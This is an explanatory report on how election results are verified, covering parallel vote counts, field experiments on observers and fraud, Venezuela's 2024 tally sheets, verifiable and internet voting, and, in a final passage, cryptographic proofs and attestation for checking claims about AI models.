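Observers who visit a few polling stations can't tell whether somebody later changed the totals. A parallel count is designed to detect such changes. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) sets out the steps. Organisers draw a representative sample of polling stations and send observers to each, who watch the voting all day and record the result when officials count the votes. The organisers then project the national result from the sample and compare it with the official one. They keep the list of stations secret so that nobody can run an honest count there and cheat everywhere else.

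A parallel count is more reliable than asking people how they voted. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, a guide from an American organisation that supports civic groups abroad, points out that voters may mislead an interviewer, whereas observers collect the official figures from each polling station.

Suppose a country has 50,000 polling stations of equal size and the organisers sample 400 of them. On average, Adams wins 54 per cent at these stations. Support for him varies a lot from place to place, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is then

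1.96 × 20 / √400 ≈ 2 points

Adams's share across all the polling stations is therefore probably between 52 and 56 per cent. If the election commission announces that he lost with 49 per cent, its figure is five points below the sample's. A random sample would be off by that much less than once in a million times. Unless the observers made mistakes or the sample was not random, someone changed the results between the polling stations and the national total.

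The margin depends on the number of stations sampled, because neighbours tend to vote alike and 300 votes from one village give less information than 300 votes from all over the country. If 300 people vote at each station, the sample covers 120,000 votes. A random sample of 120,000 individual votes would have a margin of only 0.3 points, but the margin for a sample of stations is wider. Halving it to one point takes about 1,600 stations, and even then the count could not settle a race that Adams won by 50.4 per cent to 49.6.

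Missing reports can cause a larger error than a small sample does. If floods keep observers away from 40 of the 400 stations, and Adams won 54 per cent at the other 360 but only 34 per cent at the flooded ones, the observers' count will put him at 54 per cent, when the full sample would have put him at 52. That error is as large as the whole margin, and a bigger sample won't help if observers still can't reach the same kinds of places.

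Even a very small sample can be useful. In Haiti in 1990, the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS) ran a joint count based on 1 per cent of the votes, designed only to show whether a second round was needed. According to the ACE Project, an online library on elections, it ended up being used in place of the official count, which was long delayed and left out about a quarter of the votes.

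A parallel count takes each station's result as given and, unlike a risk-limiting audit, does not re-examine ballots. If officials stuff a ballot box before the count, the station's result includes the fake votes and the sample reproduces them. The method also can't detect false names on the register, candidates whom officials kept off the ballot, or threats and bribes before polling day.

Observers can fill part of this gap by recording how the voting went. NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count* notes that such reports describe the whole country because the stations form a random sample. If observers saw ballot stuffing at 20 of the 400 stations, the organisers could estimate that it happened at about 5 per cent of all stations, give or take two points. That would be an underestimate if the observers' presence had stopped some people from cheating.

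### Whether observers reduce fraud

Comparing observed elections with unobserved ones does not show whether observers make a difference, because governments choose when to invite them. According to *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, cross-country studies more often link international monitoring with no effect or a harmful one. Several researchers have therefore compared polling stations within a single election.

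*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2007) studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which monitors reported widespread fraud in favour of the incumbent, Robert Kocharian. The staff who assigned polling stations to observer teams knew little about the stations except their locations, so the process resembled random assignment. Observers visited 42 per cent of stations in the first round, and Kocharian's share of the vote was 5.8 points lower at those stations than elsewhere. This lowered his national share by about 2.4 points. He officially won 49.48 per cent, just short of the majority he needed, so the observers may have forced him into a runoff.

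However, the choice of stations was not random. Observers reached about 70 per cent of stations in the capital but only 26 per cent in one northern region. If Kocharian was simply less popular in the places they visited, a gap would have appeared even without fraud. Allowing for the difference between towns and countryside reduced the gap only slightly, to 5.5 points. Kocharian also did about four points worse in the runoff at stations that observers had visited only in the first round. That could mean that one visit had a lasting effect, but it could equally mean that voters there had never liked him much.

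Observers may also affect votes in ways other than stopping fraud. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, researchers helped the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, assign its observers at random. The incumbent did better where the observers went, although nobody had accused her of cheating.

A party that finds an observer at one place can cheat at another instead. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), tested this during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. The electoral commission had expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some had lost their voter cards, but the two main parties accused each other of bringing in supporters to register illegally.

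Ichino and Schündeln worked with CODEO, a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups. They chose 13 constituencies at random to receive observers and kept another 26 for comparison. Within the 13, they sent observers to about a quarter of the local areas, also chosen at random. The number of registered voters had grown by about 26 per cent on average since 2004. In areas with an observer, it grew by 3.5 percentage points less than in other areas of the same constituency. But registration in an area grew by about 2.7 points more for each observed area within five kilometres, which suggests that party agents had driven some of their supporters to nearby areas to register. An analysis that didn't account for neighbouring areas would have shown no clear effect.

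A larger experiment at Ghana's 2012 general election gave a more favourable result. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, by Golden, Kramon and colleagues, describes how they and Joseph Asunka randomly assigned 1,000 of CODEO's 4,000 observers. The observers covered 30, 50 or 80 per cent of polling stations, depending on the constituency. The team looked for ballot boxes that held more ballots than people had cast, and for stations with more votes than registered voters. Stations with an observer were about 60 per cent less likely to show these signs of fraud.

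If parties were moving their fraud elsewhere, it should have risen most at the few unwatched stations in heavily observed constituencies. The team found an average increase of only 13 per cent in excess votes at those stations. In competitive constituencies, observers reduced fraud even at stations they did not visit, but in party strongholds a great deal of fraud moved to unwatched stations, perhaps because local agents there had better information and connections.

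In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, much of the cheating happened after the polling stations had closed. For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) had researchers photograph the tally sheets at polling centres, then compared them with the figures officials published about a month later. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed at 78 per cent of locations. Honest mistakes could explain some of the differences, but they can't easily explain why candidates connected to the officials in charge of adding up the votes gained an average of 3.5 votes per station, about 14 per cent of their usual vote there.

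Callen and Long also tested whether a warning would help. From a list of 471 polling centres, they chose 238 at random and sent the managers a letter saying that the sheets would be photographed. Candidates' agents damaged or stole election materials at 8.1 per cent of the centres that received the letter, compared with 18.9 per cent of the others. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell by about a quarter. Unlike in Ghana, the fraud did not seem to move to neighbouring centres. Being within a kilometre of another centre that received the letter was associated with a further drop of about seven votes. One possible reason is that officials altered the Afghan totals at provincial offices, where they could not be sure which sheets had been photographed.

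### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 tested the same idea on a much larger scale. The incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, ran against Edmundo González. The main opposition alliance had put González forward after the authorities barred its first choice, María Corina Machado.

Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, explains how Venezuela's voting system works. A voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen. The machine prints a slip showing the choice, which the voter checks and puts in a ballot box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's votes and a QR code containing the same figures. It sends its result to the electoral council only after printing the sheet. Each candidate's witness is entitled to a copy, which works much like a cryptographic commitment, since the council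 can't later change the machine's result without contradicting the copies that opposition witnesses hold.

Because the sheet alone doesn't prove that the machine counted correctly, poll workers open about half of the ballot boxes, chosen at random on the spot, and count the slips by hand in front of the witnesses. Officials strengthened this check after a 2004 referendum, when they had audited only 1 per cent of boxes and a flawed sample left lasting doubts. The council must also publish every machine's result so that anyone can compare it with the sheets.

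In 2024 the council did not do this. Shortly after midnight it announced that Maduro had won by 51.2 per cent to 44.2. It blamed a cyberattack for the missing details, but offered no evidence of one and cancelled three audits that could have checked for it. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the Colombian observer group MOE, records that the council's second announcement, on 2 August, gave Maduro 6,408,844 votes and González 5,326,104, with almost 97 per cent of tally sheets in.

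The opposition had prepared for this. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers helped photograph the tally sheets, scan their QR codes and take them to local offices. According to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*, Machado announced within 24 hours that her side had more than two thirds of the sheets. The opposition then put the images on a public website. By late August it had sheets from 25,073 machines, or 83 per cent of the total, and they showed González with 67 per cent of the vote.

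The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. González had 7.30 million votes on the published sheets and Maduro had 3.32 million. Even if all 3.27 million registered voters at the remaining stations had voted for Maduro, he would still have lost by about 700,000 votes. The official figures covered nearly the whole country but gave González almost two million fewer votes than the published sheets alone, so they can't be reconciled with the sheets.

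### Were the sheets genuine?

The opposition had an interest in the result, so outsiders checked its evidence in several ways. For *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* (2024), AP journalists decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 images of tally sheets. Their count of 10.26 million votes also showed González far ahead. This confirmed the opposition's arithmetic, but not that the sheets came from polling stations on election day.

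Videos from that night helped with the second point. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports that videos of poll workers reading out the results matched the published sheets, apart from minor discrepancies in some videos. Photographs from stations that Maduro had won also matched. Maduro's witnesses were entitled to copies too, and by late August Kronick knew of no credible sheet that contradicted the opposition's.

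The hand counts make it very hard to believe the remaining possibility, that someone had rigged the machines to print false totals for González. A Venezuelan journalist told Kronick that poll workers probably opened closer to 30 per cent of boxes than the required half. Even at that rate, if someone had rigged only 20 machines, the chance that no one opened any of their boxes would be 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. The opposition found several dozen photographs of hand-count forms, and all the legible ones matched the machines' printed totals. The government held the full set of forms and would have had good reason to publish any that favoured Maduro.

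This argument rests partly on the government's silence, which is weaker evidence than a complete set of hand-count forms would be. But anyone who rejects the sheets has to believe that the opposition secretly rigged machines from a company the council itself chose, and that thousands of government witnesses and officials had proof of this and kept quiet.

International observers could not have established any of this alone. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes a mission of 17 people who visited 68 polling stations and watched the count at seven. They could confirm that the procedure worked and that party witnesses at all seven received their copies. They also lent the sheets credibility abroad. The Carter Center concluded that the sheets showed a clear victory for González. CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets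 proving Maduro lost presidential election* reports that a Carter Center expert told the OAS the same in October 2024.

The sheets established who had received more votes but could not show how many people had been unable to vote. Civic groups estimated that up to three million eligible Venezuelans in the country were missing from the register, and only 69,211 of the millions who had emigrated could vote abroad.

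The proof did not put the winner in office either. The United States accepted that González had won, but Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had still not taken a position when Kronick wrote in August. González went into exile in Spain, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. American forces captured Maduro a year later, and his vice-president took over, not González. Proof of the true result could discredit Maduro's claim to have won, but no Venezuelan court or election authority was willing to act on it.

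### Friendly observers and conflicting verdicts

Governments that intend to cheat often invite observers anyway, because refusing looks suspicious. Between 1960 and 1989, observers attended only about 10 per cent of the elections that people had serious reason to distrust in advance. After 1989, they attended 69 per cent. A government can limit the risk of being caught by choosing which observers to invite. Venezuela had agreed with the opposition to invite European Union observers, but withdrew the invitation two months before the vote.

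The Declaration helps outsiders tell a serious mission from one that is friendly to the government, because they can ask who paid for it, who chose its members and what it saw. Most voters will never ask, and a government that dominates broadcasting, as in Venezuela, can make sure they hear the friendlier verdict. But a government still takes a risk when it invites a credible mission. The Carter Center had obtained a written guarantee that it could speak freely, and two days after the Venezuelan vote it stated that the election could not "be considered democratic."

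Honest missions can disagree too. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, South African observers called the outcome legitimate, while Commonwealth observers reported that conditions had not allowed voters to express their will freely. The ACE Project traces the Declaration to observers' experience in Zimbabwe, but common standards have not removed the problem, because observers judging a whole election have to weigh, for example, a fair count against an unfair campaign. *Improving Electoral Integrity* adds that such judgments rest largely on anecdotes. A parallel count checks only the vote tally, but two teams that count properly should get nearly the same result.

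Fraud can also move to an earlier stage of the election. Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* summarises the work of the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, who argue that some governments have replaced ballot stuffing with manipulation before polling day, which observers are less likely to criticise. They use Armenia after 2003 as an example and warn that the newer tactics often do more harm to the way a country is governed. If they are right, a count may be clean partly because observers have pushed the cheating out of sight. Missions can respond by arriving earlier, and Ghana's registration experiment shows that observers can have some effect months before a vote. But a random sample of polling stations cannot measure the damage done by controlling the courts or intimidating the press.

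Observers can also spread doubt about a sound election. In Detroit in 2020, Republican witnesses at the count of postal ballots swore that they had seen fraud. A judge found their account not credible and noted that they had not fully understood the procedure. Paper records make such disputes easier to settle. In Venezuela in 2013, Henrique Capriles alleged fraud after losing to Maduro by about 224,000 votes. Officials extended the hand count to every ballot box, and the paper slips matched the machine totals. They also searched for people who had voted more than once and found at most about 11,000 cases, far too few to change the result.

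Capriles still refused to accept the result, but governments across Latin America and Europe accepted it, and the opposition took part in the next parliamentary election. The system that exposed a false result in 2024 had earlier supported Maduro's claim to victory when he really won, which is a good reason to believe it on both occasions. Ordinary people can also follow the evidence, which would matter under the German court's standard. Anyone can read a tally sheet, compare it with the one from their own polling station and add it to the others.

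### Money and reach in 2025 and 2026

The number of organisations that endorse the Declaration has grown from 21 to 54, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025). At that meeting, in December 2025, they discussed "increasing resource and operational constraints". The statement gives no figures, and it is unclear how many missions organisations have cancelled or cut back since. One clear cause of the strain is that the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. USAID had long paid for election monitoring and had helped to fund the Afghan experiment.

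A parallel count needs hundreds of trained observers on a single day, and having more endorsers does not supply them. Groups in poor countries often rely on foreign grants to train and transport observers. Party witnesses don't depend on such grants, but few opposition movements could find as many volunteers as Venezuela's did, and those volunteers took their photographs while the government was already arresting party activists.

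## Why some methods spread and others did not

Some of the methods described so far decide national elections, while others never got beyond a pilot.

| Method | Who checks | What people must trust | If a check fails | Who pays | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | Voters, and anyone with a checking program | The voter's computer, unless enough voters challenge; trustees, for secrecy | Voters can't prove that a browser changed their vote | The organisation, using free software | Universities, societies and clubs |
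| Scantegrity II | Voters and outside auditors | That enough voters look up their codes; trustees, for secrecy | The code is evidence, and officials can count the paper | Researchers, with city staff and materials | None known since 2011 |
| STAR-Vote | Voters and officials | That voters read their printed ballots | Officials can count the paper | Travis County, until it gave up | Never used |
| ElectionGuard | Voters, and anyone with a verifier | The scanner, unless voters challenge it or officials count the paper | No fixed rule, but officials can count the paper | Microsoft and its partners | Pilots and a few small elections |
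| Swiss internet voting | Voters at home and a cantonal commission | The people who print the codes; the commission | The voter stops and votes on paper | Cantons, the federal government and Swiss Post | Five cantons |
| Estonian internet voting | Voters with a phone and appointed auditors | The auditors | The voter can vote again but can hardly prove the fault | The state | About half of voters in 2023 |
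| German hand counts | Anyone who attends | The people watching other polling stations | Officials recount | Public authorities | All Bundestag elections |
| Risk-limiting audits | Officials, with the public watching | That the paper is complete and officials are honest | Officials draw more ballots, up to a full hand count | State and county election offices | Seven American states require them |
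| Parallel counts | Observers or party witnesses | The observers, and the count at each station | Organisers publish the gap, but only courts or officials can act | Donors, parties and volunteers | Individual elections, often where voters distrust officials |

### Paper's partial victory

The table shows that paper has mostly prevailed over cryptography in polling places. But cryptographic voting is well established where voters have no paper ballot, as in Switzerland, Estonia and the organisations that use Helios. Strict audits of paper are also less common than one might expect from their reputation, since only seven of the 50 American states require them.

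Voting without paper does not by itself lead to the use of cryptography. Kiniry and Zimmerman, in *An open engine for checking ballots*, point out that some American military and overseas voters return their marked ballots by email, fax or an online system, depending on state law. An emailed ballot gives the voter no proof that it arrived unchanged. Swiss law required a method that provides such proof, and the people running elections in organisations that use Helios chose one.

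### What 33 election experts thought

In *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) asked whether end-to-end verifiability could spread in American polling places. Most of the team worked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They found only four American elections in which people had voted in person on such a system, but their list omits Takoma Park's second such election, in 2011.

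The team interviewed 33 experts between March and June 2024, for about 48 minutes on average. Nine specialised in cybersecurity, nine in running or supporting elections, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. The interviewers first asked what damages and what improves voters' trust in elections, and asked about end-to-end verifiability only at the end. Eleven experts, six of them from cybersecurity, had already brought it up.

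The interviewers then asked each expert to describe the idea. Three declined because they knew too little about it. Of the 30 who tried, 22 gave a reasonable description by a lenient standard, which required mentioning only one of the three checks. Five others were partly wrong, four of them about how the system keeps votes secret. The experts had more than 20 years' experience of elections on average, so ordinary voters would probably do worse.

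Even the cybersecurity experts were divided, with six doubting that the technology would be effective or practical. The usability experts were mostly negative. Critics said that the technology makes elections more complicated, depends on extra steps that voters may skip, and detects errors without indicating how to correct them. Accessibility experts added that a blind voter can't use a confirmation code that exists only on paper.

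Supporters answered that voters deserve direct evidence instead of assurances that good people are in charge. Newspapers, parties and universities could each write a program to check the count, and voters could rely on whichever program they trusted. Several experts suggested starting with paper ballots and adding the cryptography to them, so officials could go back to the paper if something went wrong.

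The study is better evidence of which arguments people make than of how common those arguments are. The team found its experts through its own contacts and people those contacts recommended. It interviewed no voters and no serving election officials, who were busy with the presidential election, although ten of the experts had previously run elections.

### Testing the explanations

Many of the experts thought people would not trust what they can't understand. "You can't create voter confidence with math," one said. In Germany, the 2009 ruling gives this concern legal force. But many Estonians vote online, and few of them could follow a proof that officials shuffled the votes correctly. Two experts compared verifiable voting to flying, because passengers trust aircraft they couldn't explain. Haney and colleagues replied that passengers at least know what an aircraft does, whereas voters may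 not know what end-to-end verifiability is for. But they also cite Swiss research in which voters with mistaken ideas about a voting system were not necessarily less willing to use it. Officials' understanding may matter more than voters', because an official who can't explain a system is unlikely to buy it.

When few voters check their votes, the evidence is weaker, but this doesn't seem to determine which systems governments adopt. In College Park, only four voters challenged a ballot, which left the scanner almost untested. Governments have adopted other systems with the same weakness. Only about one in twenty Estonian online voters checks their vote. In Georgia, in-person voters use a machine that prints their ballot, although few people in the Michigan experiment noticed when such a machine had changed a vote.

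A check can also raise an alarm that nobody knows how to resolve, as the verifier did in College Park. One expert feared that a small error would make a sound election look "completely compromised". Another thought that voters are better off knowing about a fault even if they cannot prove it. This problem does not easily explain why Takoma Park dropped Scantegrity II, which gave voters usable evidence and kept the paper as a fallback. Georgia, by contrast, has expanded its audits even though its law does not specify whether an audit can change the result.

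STAR-Vote failed because vendors had little reason to build it. Certifiers have been slow too. Federal guidelines have accepted end-to-end cryptography in principle since 2021, but Haney and colleagues reported in 2026 that there was still no procedure for evaluating it. Their experts said that vendors wait for officials to ask for the technology, while officials wait for somebody else to prove it. Free software did not remove the commercial problem. Microsoft gave ElectionGuard away, but no vendor is known to sell it as a standard feature. Vendors could already win certification with paper alone, so cryptography meant extra work without opening a new market.

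Cryptographic voting may have spread less because paper was already good enough, but that doesn't explain what happened in Travis County or Estonia. Officials in Fulton needed only 15 minutes to count every ballot by hand. Benaloh and colleagues, who design verifiable systems, partly agree that paper can be enough. They wrote that good safeguards exist for an election held entirely in person, with simple rules and hand-counted paper, and that the most vulnerable systems have the most to gain from cryptography. Travis County had no satisfactory system to keep, because its old machines produced no paper. It wanted the cryptography but ended up with paper because that was what it could buy. Estonia introduced online voting even though its paper system worked, and online voting offers voters convenience as well as proofs.

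Another possibility is that cryptography addresses doubts that voters don't have. One expert said that most people believe their own vote was counted correctly but worry that other people voted illegally. The reaction to the 2026 audit in Texas fits this explanation well, because one prominent critic wanted an investigation into voters' eligibility. Venezuela's 2024 election is a counterexample, because the dispute there was about the count.

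Americans' confidence in the count is also easy to shake. *Entries Tagged "voting"* includes an essay by Schneier, Ryan Shandler and Anthony DeMattee about a survey of more than 3,000 voters around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers showed some voters fictional news reports of cyberattacks, which lowered trust in the election even when the target was the power grid. Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post. More technology would not necessarily reassure voters. One of the NIST study's experts warned that merely telling voters about a security feature can alarm them.

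Lost keys explain very little of why some methods have not spread so far, although they caused the most dramatic failures. The IACR had to void its election in 2025, and Basel-Stadt lost 2,048 votes in 2026. Both failures came long after Takoma Park dropped Scantegrity and Travis County gave up STAR-Vote, so they can't explain those decisions. They haven't driven away existing users either. The IACR repeated its election under a safer rule, and five Swiss cantons offered internet voting in November 2026. Lost keys may still make future buyers more cautious.

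### The American dispute over internet voting

People may also have come to see verifiable voting as a kind of internet voting and rejected both. The recent American dispute makes this plausible, but STAR-Vote is evidence against it, because that system was designed for polling places and failed for other reasons. The experts in the NIST study also distinguished between the two. None questioned the security strengths of in-person verifiable voting, although some noted that security specialists consider returning ballots electronically risky.

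The U.S. Vote Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Americans abroad to vote, published a study by the software company Galois called *The Future of Voting* (Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues 2015). The study recommended that any public election on the internet be end-to-end verifiable. It also advised against any internet voting until verifiable systems were widely used in polling places and officials had learned from them. The researchers called for more research but could not say whether anyone would ever build an internet system that met all their requirements.

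Verifiable systems never became common in polling places, but people kept proposing online voting. In 2017, Washington State considered letting all its voters return ballots by email, as overseas voters already could. Josh Benaloh told legislators the bill was dangerous. According to Northwest News Network's *Opponents of E-Voting in Washington State Call Proposed Bill Dangerous* (2017), he believed online voting had a future but warned that if someone altered his emailed vote, he would probably never know.

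The main American campaigner for voting by phone is Bradley Tusk, who has backed trials in West Virginia, the Seattle area, Denver and elsewhere, according to StateScoop. His philanthropic organisation paid the company Free & Fair to develop VoteSecure, a cryptographic core for online voting, beginning in July 2024. The Mobile Voting Foundation (2025), which Tusk also backs, announced VoteSecure's release in November 2025 and said that two vendors had promised to start building it into their products in 2026. Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, two contributors to the 2015 study, led the public defence of VoteSecure.

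Critics responded within weeks. Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) stressed that VoteSecure was only a component and that Tusk's past and current pilots had relied on "plain old unverifiable internet voting." In January, 21 computer scientists signed a broader statement, Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026). They argued that a virus on a phone can change a vote after the voter has reviewed it, and that a single attacker could change a very large number of votes this way.

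The statement also covers verifiable systems. Voters need a separate app to check their ballots, and the signatories expect only a tiny fraction of voters to use one. Unlike Helios, VoteSecure lets voters check the same ballot they then cast. This is easier to understand, but a voter could extract the secret random numbers from the checking device and use them to prove to a vote buyer how they voted.

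The cryptographers Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira also found that VoteSecure was open to a "clash attack", in which two voters unknowingly check the same ballot. Kiniry and Zimmerman report that outside researchers found three flaws in the first releases. They say that they have corrected all three and that no public election has used VoteSecure. They compare it to a car engine, because a vendor must still build the rest of the voting system, including a procedure for failed checks. They argue that some places already use remote voting and more will follow, so the core of such systems should at least be open to inspection.

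The signatories are right that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Suppose a virus changes 1,000 votes and cannot detect which voters will check theirs. If 2 per cent check, about 20 people will see the wrong name, but officials cannot know whether they are telling the truth and can hardly cancel an election on their word. But the signatories go too far when they conclude that verification "doesn't add any useful security". With an emailed ballot, those 20 people would have noticed nothing. Verification at least gives officials a warning to investigate, even if that is not enough to make internet voting safe for a public election.

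Four of the signatories, Ronald Rivest, Philip Stark, Vanessa Teague and Poorvi Vora, had written the 2014 pamphlet on end-to-end verifiability with Benaloh. Their position was consistent, since Benaloh and colleagues had already called the risks of internet voting "very substantial". But legislators who see leading experts reject a system described as end-to-end verifiable may not ask whether the same objections apply to voting in a polling place.

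Several states considered online ballot return in 2026. Verified Voting (2026) opposed a Maryland bill to let certain voters return ballots online, citing the scientists' statement and an assessment by four federal agencies. The agencies called electronic return "high risk" even with safeguards and recommended returning ballots on paper. Washington State passed a law that orders only a feasibility study of an online portal for voters who are overseas, in the military, disabled or members of Native American tribes (Ballotpedia, 2026). A Colorado bill would have allowed online return in local elections (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Authorize Local Electronic Ballot Return*). Nix (2026), in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack*, argued that recent advances had made it safe to offer mobile voting to many more people.

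Even these proposals include a paper record. The Washington State Legislature required any portal in the study to be able to produce an auditable paper record where the ballot arrives, and the Colorado bill would have required officials to copy each vote onto a paper ballot. Officials could then audit the count, but if a virus had already changed a vote, the paper would record the changed vote.

In October 2026, Estonia's electoral committee decided to allow voting by phone as well as by computer in the 2027 parliamentary election, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). The Supreme Court overturned the decision a month later. Nasz Dziennik's *Estonia* (2026) reports that the judges cited the danger of abuse and advances in AI. They also thought the state could not realistically enforce election law against Google and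 Apple, whose app stores would distribute the voting app.

### How researchers explain the slow adoption

The people who design verifiable voting systems disagree about what held the systems back. Dan Wallach, who led the STAR-Vote team, blamed slow certification and vendors whose customers weren't asking for cryptography. In their 2015 study, Dzieduszycka-Suinat and colleagues put more of the blame on designers. They observed that nearly all designs for verifiable internet voting had put security ahead of usability, and warned that neither officials nor voters would adopt a system too hard to use. Benaloh and colleagues noted that poll workers have to follow unfamiliar procedures exactly, or the evidence may not convince anyone. They were still optimistic at the time, and expected Travis and Dallas counties to begin using STAR-Vote around 2018.

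Some supporters of verifiable voting have since lowered their aims. One cybersecurity expert who spoke to Haney and colleagues no longer expected voters to be able to check the whole path of their vote in large elections, but still wanted to use parts of the technology to protect the count. MERGE similarly leaves the checking to auditors.

Assembly Voting, which sells verifiable online voting, is more hopeful. Its *Breaking Down Three Expert Concerns about End-to-End Verifiable Voting* attributes voters' scepticism to a lack of experience and argues that people trust aircraft because of decades of safe flights. Voters in the American pilots mostly responded well, which gives this some support. But voters' lack of experience can't explain why so few places tried the technology.

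### What the cases cannot separate

Each American polling place that used a cryptographic system also had paper ballots, and none could have bought a federally certified system that relied on cryptography instead of paper. Officials elsewhere may therefore have ignored cryptographic systems because paper satisfied them, or because nobody was selling an alternative. The two causes reinforce each other, since vendors have no reason to develop an alternative for customers who are satisfied with paper. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see what counties choose when they can buy certified systems with and without cryptography at similar prices.

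Poor understanding is just as hard to separate from a lack of checking. Many voters in College Park wrongly believed they had challenged a ballot, and people who don't know what a check is can't decide to carry one out. Haney and colleagues cite earlier research that found voters won't verify their vote unless they understand why they should. Clearer instructions might therefore solve both problems, but voters might also understand the check and still not do it.

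Swiss online voting differs from voting at American polling places in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one of them. For example, it has no paper ballot, and its supplier is state-owned. The legal requirement for verifiability probably mattered a great deal, because it gave Swiss Post a reason to build a verifiable system when American vendors would not. But no country has imposed the same requirement on polling places that already use paper, so nobody knows whether a law alone would have been enough.

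The cases are also less independent than they look, because the same few people worked on many of them. Benaloh contributed to Helios, STAR-Vote and ElectionGuard, and Stark contributed to STAR-Vote and risk-limiting audits. Adida created Helios and then founded VotingWorks, which gave election offices ready-made software for auditing paper ballots. Audits may have spread partly because an organisation was devoted to helping officials use them, while Scantegrity II depended on academics with other jobs.

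## Cryptographic verification of AI: what exists and who uses it

There are four main ways to check a claim about an AI model. A developer can publish a cryptographic proof, let someone re-run part of the training, have a chip sign a statement about its software (remote attestation), or let outsiders test the model. By late 2026, companies were selling services that use attestation, and outside evaluators were testing some models. Cryptographic proofs had been generated for a model with 400 billion parameters, but only in research prototypes.

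| Method | A claim it can settle | What the checker learns | What they must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | This committed model gave this answer | The answer, but not the weights | The proof software, and that the commitment is to the right model | Roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of the answer |
| Sampled re-running | The developer trained the model with the declared data and method | Weights and data from the parts drawn | That the developer did no undeclared training elsewhere | The share of the run repeated, plus storage |
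| Remote attestation | This server runs this published code | Which code is running | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and whoever reviewed the code | Special hardware, but no proof to compute |
| Human evaluators | The model can or can't do a dangerous task | Whatever the developer lets them see | Their skill and independence, and that they tested the model in use | Staff time and computing |

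### Proving which model gave an answer

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model gave a particular reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each request then needs its own proof of about 19 MB, which an ordinary processor can check in about 20 seconds.

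Checking is faster than repeating the work because a random test can expose a wrong result. A language model mostly multiplies tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose a table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39). Before the calculation, a customer secretly picks two random numbers, say 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows into one: 2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32). If the output is right, 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 must equal 2 × 17 + 7 × 39, and both are 307. If the server returned 40 instead of 39, the second sum would be 314. Even with thousands of rows, the customer multiplies only one combined row by the input.

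A system called *Maverick* (2026) delegates a model's multiplications to a server and lets the customer check them with stored data of this kind. For Meta's Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the server does no work beyond answering. But preparing the stored data requires the weights, and a server that learned the secret numbers could cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems because the checker needs only a commitment to the weights, and the software computes the random numbers from published values, as Helios does. Anyone can therefore repeat the check.

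Proof systems have improved quickly. The first row below comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the last from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Parameters | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
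|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 223 s | 19 MB per request | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at rental prices for the single GPU it uses.

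FlashProve's published speed of about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second is easy to misread because it includes the tokens in the prompt. Solberg points out that under the default settings, each proof checks only one new token. The system takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token on its own but is much more efficient when it handles 24 requests together.

Answering a multiple-choice question takes only one token, so a developer could commit to a model, run it on 1,000 published questions and prove every answer in about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Anyone could then score the answers without seeing the weights. The proof would rule out the use of a different model, but it couldn't show that the questions measured anything useful or that the developer hadn't trained the model on them.

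### How far the proofs are from the best models

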